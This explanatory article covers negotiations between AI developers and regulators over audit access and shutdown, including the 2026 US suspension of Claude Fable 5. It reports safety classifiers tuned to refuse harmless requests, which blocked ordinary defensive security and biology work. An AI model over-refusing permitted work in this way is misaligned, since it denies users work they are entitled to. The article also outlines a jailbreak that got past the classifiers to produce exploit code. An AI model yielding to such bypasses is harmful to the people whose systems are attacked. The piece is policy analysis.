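# Negotiation between AI developers and regulators over audit access and shutdown

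## What developers and regulators bargain over

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Each knows things about its own models that no government knows, such as what a model can do with its safeguards off. A government may have the legal power to restrict a model or have it switched off. The two sides therefore bargain over audit access and shutdown. Audit access covers what an outside examiner may see, query, run or copy, and whom the examiner may interview. Bargaining over shutdown concerns who may order a model to stop, on what evidence, and on what terms it may start again.

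Before any actual shutdown, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons for government involvement in *Frontier AI Regulation*: dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and go unnoticed, a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model it has released, and capabilities spread quickly once they exist. They did not think the models of 2023 posed severe risks yet. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) recounts that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

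### The parties and what each controls

The developer is the company that trains a model and controls its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer also holds the training data, the internal test results and the usage logs, and employs the staff who can explain them. An outsider may not know which models exist. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, developers keep intermediate versions saved during training, internal research models, previews for partners and variants for single customers.

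A regulator is a public body with legal power to investigate the developer, fine it, or issue orders that courts will enforce. In the United States, it is hard to say who fills this role, since Perez finds no AI-specific American legal instrument that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The Commerce Department acted in June 2026 through export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes.

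Government testing institutes are not regulators, and developers give them access voluntarily. The US institute, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until it was renamed in 2026, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The institute has no statutory power to block a model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading systems before and after release and passes its findings to the developers so that they can strengthen safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Britain had announced no mandatory pre-release testing when eWeek's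 *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* appeared in August 2026. The institutes control only their expertise and, in the American case, the ability to test in classified settings.

Private auditors, such as the research organisation METR, have technical skill and a reputation for independence, but no right of entry. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and work under confidential contracts whose terms regulators rarely see.

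Many models run in data centres rented from cloud providers, though some developers, such as Google, own theirs. Whoever operates the data centre can stop a model without the developer's help, provided that the model runs nowhere else. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that shutting down systems confined to data centres is relatively straightforward.

Customers range from people with a chatbot subscription to firms that have built a model into their own products. They control their use and spending, and the largest may hold customised weights in their own data centre. Stopping a model affects them first. In August 2026, TechTarget, a trade publication, advised chief information officers to provide for such interventions in their contracts with AI vendors before regulation requires it.

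### Kinds of audit access

With black-box access, an examiner can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but cannot see its inner workings. An auditor might spend three weeks using the developer's programming interface to test a model on the auditor's own unpublished hacking problems, then report whether the model gave reliable help with any novel attack. Most outside evaluators get only this level of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should be the minimum in any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being examined and works whatever the system's internal design.

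Partial access takes several forms short of full inspection. The most common is access to a model with its safeguards removed. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, so a test of the public version may measure these safeguards rather than the model's underlying capability. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, NIST reported that developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Other forms let the examiner retrain the model on chosen data or see the probability it assigns to each possible next word.

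The terms for levels of audit access are not fully settled. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access to a model without safeguards as black-box, because the examiner still sees only the model's outputs, and reserves "grey-box" for a limited view of the internals or the ability to retrain the model. An agreement that promised only "black-box access" would leave the parties to argue later about whether the developer must remove the safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt one shared set of terms.

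White-box access lets an examiner inspect and analyse a model's weights and internal computations. Examiners can use it to search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in the model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A black-box tester has to happen to try the trigger, whereas an examiner with the weights can look for anomalies in the model's internal representations. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), white-box methods often detect backdoors that black-box testing misses, but both face significant challenges.

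Developers fear giving examiners access to model weights most, because a leaked copy cannot be recalled. But examiners can inspect weights without being able to copy them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls this "de facto white-box" access, in which examiners indirectly run any analysis they like on the model. In practice, the model stays on the developer's servers, and the examiner works through a controlled interface or comes to the developer's premises.

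Developers and regulators also bargain over access to documents, logs, training records and staff. White-box access to a model typically does not include the training data, so an examiner who wants it has to ask for it separately. The most limited form of disclosure is a written statement from the company. Charnock and colleagues report that METR, after testing a model from OpenAI, received an attestation that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a fuller form, which includes samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, information on past incidents, and interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff. With these, an auditor can check whether the company followed its own release procedure for a given model, which cannot be established by querying the model.

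Developers and regulators also bargain over how much time examiners get. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had about a week. Specialists disagree about how much access an examiner needs, but even a right to inspect everything is of little use to an examiner who has only five days.

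### From blocked accounts to full shutdown

Lawmakers and engineers mostly treat full shutdown as the last step in a graduated response, a sequence of measures from mild to severe. The fullest American list of these measures is in a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

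At the mild end, a developer blocks particular accounts, or a pattern of use that looks dangerous, and other users don't notice. It can also disable a capability, for instance by switching off the model's web access or refusing a class of requests. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June case, by building in filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Throttling cuts the model's computing power or the rate at which it answers, which slows whatever it is doing without ending it. Returning to an earlier model removes the new one from service but leaves customers with a model they can use.

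Withdrawal from the market is a larger step because it ends all outside access, though the developer's own staff may keep using the model. Stopping a training run affects a model before it has any customers. A second pending House bill would allow this. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. In a full shutdown, no copy under the developer's control runs for anyone. A model shut down by an order under the AI Kill Switch Act could still be restarted later, because the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records.

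These measures are hard to rank by severity because they affect different parties. Halting a training run may set a developer back badly without affecting customers, while withdrawing a popular model mainly hurts the hospitals, banks and others that depend on it. Stopping a system can also cause harm. Perez compares the problem with a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release that operators meant to prevent, and the bill would have officials consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

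### The ability to stop and the authority to order it

"Kill switch" is the popular name for the technical ability to stop a model, but the term doesn't specify who may order its use. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses the ability and the authority separately. One subsection would require large developers to maintain the ability, and the next would authorize the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a response after determining that a defined type of incident has occurred. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company itself would carry out the order, and officials would have neither a button in a government building nor direct access to the company's servers.

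The legal authority to order a shutdown and the technical ability to carry it out can exist separately. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown". The opposite problem arose in June 2026, when the government claimed authority for an order against foreign nationals only, and Anthropic had no technical means of limiting it to them.

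Perez offers some evidence on which of the two is usually missing. He had two language models from rival laboratories independently code about 1,400 entries in a public database of AI incidents, and kept 1,213 of them for analysis. In roughly 80 percent of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, legal authority was mostly what was missing for informational, economic and societal harms. Technical capacity was mostly what was missing for physical harms and for agentic systems, meaning AI that acts through software tools with little supervision. Machine coding of incident reports is imprecise, and few of those incidents resemble the shutdown of a frontier model. Still, the finding is evidence against any plan that provides only the technical capacity to stop a system or only the legal authority to order a stop.

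### Why law does not settle the matter

A statute does not necessarily end the bargaining. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

The rules leave gaps, partly on purpose, because legislators cannot foresee every case. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues think could mean anything from plain querying with minimal information to full inspection, depending on the model and the state of the art. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave timing open by requiring a company to comply "as soon as practicable". It would exempt what companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, but it does not specify how deep an official inspection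 may go, and it permits "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Defying an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. Officials setting the sum would have to weigh good-faith efforts and voluntary disclosure, so both sides could estimate how much cooperation would reduce a penalty. The bill contains no test for lifting an order. In the June case, access came back in stages after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the bypass that worried the government.

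The regulator would depend on the developer's knowledge even if the bill were worded much more tightly. A model's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend is one of the events that could trigger an order under the bill. To establish that, officials need to know what the developer intended and what the model did. The company holds most of the evidence for both, and would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Subpoenas help officials who already know what to ask for, which is why Anderljung and colleagues placed disclosure duties, monitoring and whistleblower protection beside enforcement powers. Capabilities can also come to light after release, so the company may be bargaining over facts that it does not yet have.

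Developers have reasons to limit access other than hiding danger. Providing access takes staff time and can delay a release. Examiners who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and even the word probabilities mentioned above can let a skilled examiner infer a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues believe that technical controls and safeguards borrowed from other industries can probably contain these risks. They also suggest that common standards would reduce the time both sides spend negotiating terms.

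| Party | What it wants | What it can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Safe weights and trade secrets, releases on schedule, a clear route back to service after a stop | Access, records, staff time, repaired safeguards, and the actual carrying out of a stop |
| Regulator | Early warning, evidence it can check, a stop that works | Permission to operate or resume, confidentiality, milder measures and penalties for cooperation |
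| Government testing institute | Models before release and without safeguards, enough time to test them | Expert testing, classified facilities, findings that improve safeguards |
| Private auditor | Deeper access, independence, freedom to publish | A judgement that outsiders may trust more than the company's own |
| Cloud provider | Clear instructions and paying tenants | Records of computer use, and a second place at which to stop a model |
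| Customers | Continuous service, notice of a stop, a fallback | Revenue, reports of faults, suspension of their own use |

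## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes the June 2026 order as the first use of US export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use. Journalists obtained the Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic, and the company issued two long written statements. The telephone calls that led to the order are harder to reconstruct, because the accounts come from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic, and they conflict.

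### The launch and Amazon's report

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the company first gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms, then to about 40 more, so that they could patch their own software before attackers found the same flaws. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing.

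On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a particularly important safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and block it when it looks like harmful hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, and called these extra refusals a safety margin.

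A source close to the company told Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government several times that the release was coming, and that officials had not objected. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic goes further, saying it had explicit approval to deploy Fable. It also says that its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch.

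Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. It had also given the government a list of 111 further organisations that would receive Mythos, many of them overseas, then added about 50 more after officials approved the list. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. The White House told Axios that it first threatened export controls over this customer. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had cut the customer off without needing a threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, Amazon's report may have given officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted.

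Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and produce code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a different source, who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

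### The request to withdraw the model

On the morning of Friday 12 June, Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met to decide how to respond. They then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who eventually joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials.

The administration says its officials spent hours asking Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily and work with them on a fix. They had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and believed they had proof. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and did not risk a broad jailbreak. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), he asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". David Sacks, a White House adviser,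 later wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

People close to Anthropic, however, told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. They deny that Anthropic ever refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was hard to reach. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials say the company told them he was at a wellness retreat, but a source close to Anthropic denies that there was any retreat.

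In both accounts, officials asked for the model to be taken down, and Amodei asked for evidence before he would agree. The accounts conflict mainly over whether the government offered repair as an alternative. If the deadline was 90 minutes, an offer of repair would have meant little, since Anthropic and the government later needed more than two weeks to agree on one.

### The directive of 12 June

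Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. that day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence to export the two models anywhere or give any "foreign person" access to them, wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on the letter, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience.

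Under the "deemed export" rule in US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a Canadian working in Chicago as well as a customer in Paris, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. It took effect immediately, and because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, everyone had lost access to both models by about 10 p.m. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

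The government probably intended this outcome. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would effectively have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official's account is accurate, the government wanted a full withdrawal from the start, and the restriction covered only foreign nationals because export law reached no further.

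### The legal instrument and what it lacked

The directive was an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use such a letter to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS does not have to write a general rule first. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. An ordinary licence application, by contrast, goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review.

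Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items at risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

Lawyers doubted that either provision fitted the case. A Fable user sends text over the internet and gets text back, but never receives the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. A bill then pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. Mayer Brown also found no precedent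 for using a country-specific provision to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

The government's best reply is that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology itself through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the reply is weak because engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover compiled code. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

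Whether or not the procedure was legal, it lacked published findings, a detailed explanation and adequate notice, which a company or a court would normally look for. Lutnick mentioned the danger of foreign military-intelligence use, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, but he didn't explain what such users could do with the models or what evidence he had. According to Anthropic, about four and a half hours passed between the first call and the letter.

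The third thing missing was a set route to reinstatement. Lutnick described how to apply for a licence, but he did not specify a test that the models would have to pass for the controls to end. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent him twelve questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked what criteria would govern lifting the order, who would decide, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

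### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic based its case on comparisons with other models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, the company said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the vulnerabilities it found were minor and already known. After fuller testing, Anthropic reported by 30 June that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

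The company also distinguishes jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor one gets a response that falls within the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. It also said that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over findings like Amazon's would therefore halt nearly all new releases.

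Some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending computer systems ordinarily ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness. However, Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and the company's description of it changed slightly. Its first statement mentioned only that vulnerabilities had been found, while its later one also mentioned the exploit code.

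The administration's case starts from Anthropic's own warnings. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that the company had judged the model too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards. The safety of the release therefore depended on those safeguards, and outsiders found a way past one of them within days of the launch. An official may reasonably worry less about what the first bypass produced than about what the next one will. Anthropic's comparison shows that the results in Amazon's report were ordinary, but it cannot rule out that someone would find something worse in the following month.

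Officials also complained about the company's attitude. One told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. The dispute over the Glasswing list helps explain why these complaints were as much about trust as about software.

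Some administration officials made a much more serious claim, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique, but Semafor could not learn what evidence supported the suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company.

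The public cannot check these claims because the government has not released the NSA's assessment or the tests that officials say its own experts ran. Days after an executive order of 2 June on AI security, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. When members of Congress asked Kessler about the basis for the letter, he said it was an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call, and pointed to CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that does such work. The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon's technique produced, but it is not known whether officials knew of something worse.

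### From impasse to reinstatement

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security specialists believe no developer can build. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were also working on a method for judging when a future jailbreak posed a serious danger, which was a more achievable aim.

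The technical argument then went through several rounds. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes, but CAISI and the NSA judged those changes inadequate and the company had to do more. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown became a central figure because he could go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. The company had strong reasons to settle, as it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $1 trillion. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the government's apparent ability to turn off the company's models was a risk to that plan.

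On 26 June Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The list held more than 100 American companies and federal agencies that the government had vetted. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and said that appropriate safeguards were in place, but kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the less powerful version, stayed under the original order.

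The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the 2 June executive order had called only for a voluntary process.

### What Anthropic gave in return

The agreement appears in Lutnick's letter of 30 June and Anthropic's post of the same day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if the company broke its commitments.

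Anthropic reported in its post that its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the old safeguards justified an emergency order, but Anthropic is the only public source for it.

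The company also made commitments about future models:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, designated agencies will get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards before broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside the government's evaluators during the tests.
- When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, Anthropic will quickly notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will also see its threat reports before publication.
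- Anthropic will set up teams dedicated to shared government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Several of these promises build on earlier practice, since Anthropic had been cooperating with the government on testing before release for nearly two years. The post doesn't specify a minimum testing period or the amount of computing power. No statute requires these promises, but Lutnick's power to reimpose the controls gave Anthropic a strong reason to keep them.

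In return, the government restored permission to operate. It did not promise to publish its evidence next time, give longer notice, or apply the same test to other developers. Anthropic said it still wanted a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process, with the same rules for every frontier developer.

### A shared scale for jailbreaks

Much of the dispute arose because there was no agreed standard for rating the severity of a jailbreak, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal of 30 June scores a jailbreak on four dimensions. Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets from it, while ease of weaponization and discoverability measure how soon it could cause harm.

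| Dimension | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on a single prompt, or on the first or second try |
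| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and available online |

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the scale for capability gain, because weaker models did the same work. Anthropic would also score it low on breadth, but the officials who spoke of the model's "full" hacking abilities would score it high. Using the scale would at least have shown the two sides where they disagreed and which experiment could settle it. The other dimensions are less favourable to Anthropic, because a request to read some code and fix its flaws takes little skill to write, and many people might think of it unprompted.

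Anthropic did not say in June how to combine the four scores or at what level a government should intervene. It committed to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The company also announced a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a programme through which outside researchers could submit new jailbreaks. The programme provides an obvious place to report a finding like Amazon's, although Amazon had notified Anthropic before Jassy spoke to the White House.

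### What the episode cost users

The suspension affected people who had no part in the dispute. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable 5 when access ended. Businesses that had built the model into their own software had to find every place where a product called it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to check for indirect routes as well, such as a sales platform that automatically adopted Anthropic's newest model. French politicians concluded that a country relying on American models could lose access to them overnight.

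Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Security professionals, whom the government wanted to protect, were among those most affected. They had already complained that Fable refused ordinary defensive work, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* expected the change to make such work even harder.

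Within days of Fable's return, some users reported that the model was worse than before. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, they found coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions blocked. Anthropic confirmed that some routine coding would fall back to the weaker Opus 4.8 and said it would try to separate misuse from legitimate requests more accurately in the following weeks. The order explains the coding complaints better than the biology ones, because Fable had restricted some biology questions since launch and the new classifier dealt with hacking. Subscribers also objected to a cap on how much of their allowance they could use on Fable before paying extra, but the published settlement terms did not require one.

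### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process before releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It showed officials what the model could do and limited the initial release at their request. On 26 June, the day of the partial release of Mythos 5, it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step toward wider availability within weeks, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was not quite the process the company thought optimal. The general release followed in July.

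No customer lost a service, because none had yet received it. OpenAI was delayed by some weeks, during which it held daily technical discussions with officials and, according to a source who spoke to Axios, did not know what Anthropic was negotiating. The government issued no public order against OpenAI, but its request came two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, when every developer knew what might happen if they refused. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary path.

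## How the bargaining works: information, threats and commitments

When Kessler told Congress that companies now knew about his bureau's tools, he was describing a change in their no-deal outcome, meaning what they would get if negotiations failed. The better a side's no-deal outcome, the stronger its bargaining position. Nash (1950) expressed this idea mathematically in *The Bargaining Problem*.

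### Splitting the gains from a deal

Nash imagined two rational people of equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences, and he listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. The two should never settle for a result when another available result is better for both. If their positions are interchangeable, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the result. Nash proved that the only settlement that meets these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, with each gain measured from that side's no-deal outcome. When money or something like it can move value between the two at a constant rate, both gain the same amount.

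In this example, which uses invented numbers, a regulator has suspended a developer's model. Restoring it would be worth 100 to the developer and 50 to the regulator before any concessions. Without a deal, the developer gets 20 and the regulator 30, so a deal raises the total from 50 to 150. If they split the gain of 100 equally, each gets 50 more than it would without a deal, which leaves the developer with 70 and the regulator with 80. To produce this split, the developer gives up 30 in concessions, such as staff time, computing power or early access to its next model.

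A concession is rarely worth exactly as much to the side that makes it as to the side that receives it. In Nash's example, two people barter household objects, including a pen worth 1 to its owner and 10 to the other man. Developers and regulators can look for similar trades. Two more weeks of testing before a release may inconvenience a developer little if the launch date is still open, but help a testing institute a great deal if it would otherwise have had one week.

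Nash restricted his 1950 paper to cases in which neither person can affect the other without the other's consent. A suspension affects the developer without its consent, so the example has to begin after the regulator has issued the order. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to threats. Each side first commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two threats together determine the no-deal outcome.

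### How a court changes the terms

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a court will lift the order. The developer would get 100 if it won and 20 if it lost, so its no-deal outcome is worth 60 on average. If the regulator's no-deal outcome is still worth 30, the surplus shrinks to 60, and the developer gets 90 and the regulator 60. The developer's concessions fall from 30 to 10 before the court has ruled.

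The estimate of 30 for the regulator's no-deal outcome is generous. If losing in court would leave the regulator with only 10, because the model would return to service unrepaired, its no-deal outcome drops to 20 and the split becomes 95 and 55.

Economists disagree with the common practice of adding every alternative to the no-deal outcome in this way. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) argues that an alternative a bargainer can take up only by leaving the talks should not affect the deal unless the bargainer would really leave, and its laboratory results supported this prediction over the conventional one. In the example, a developer that had to abandon the talks in order to sue would be giving up 70 for a gamble worth 60. The regulator could ignore the threat of a lawsuit, and the split would stay at 70 and 80. The regulator would have to offer more only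 if the developer's chance of winning rose above 62.5 percent.

So whether the court matters depends on how litigation and talks interact. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares bargainers who settle because delay leaves them worse off with those who settle because the talks might break down. Both cases lead to Nash's result if the analyst picks the right no-deal outcome for each. A ruling that could arrive at any moment and end the talks resembles a breakdown, which makes 90 and 60 the better estimate. The customer's lawsuit of June 2026 ran alongside Anthropic's negotiations in this way.

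Patience also affects the split. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a model in which two parties take turns making offers until one accepts. Both prefer an earlier agreement to a later one, and the more patient party gets the larger share. When offers follow each other quickly, a developer that loses value from delay three times as fast as the regulator gets a quarter of the surplus. A company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was, has reason to be less patient than the regulator. A government may also become impatient as hospitals and businesses complain about the loss of service.

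| Illustrative case | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| No court, equal patience | 70 | 80 |
| Even chance that a court lifts the order while talks continue | 90 | 60 |
| The same, and defeat in court also hurts the regulator | 95 | 55 |
| Even chance in court, but suing ends the talks | 70 | 80 |
| No court, and delay costs the developer three times as much | 45 | 105 |

### Access, audit frequency and fines

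A deal over access helps the regulator only if the developer keeps it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer gains 40 by cheating, for instance by skipping a costly safety test and claiming to have run it, and pays a fine of 200 if an auditor catches it. Cheating stops being profitable when the expected fine reaches 40, so deterring it requires an overall chance of being caught of at least 20 percent.

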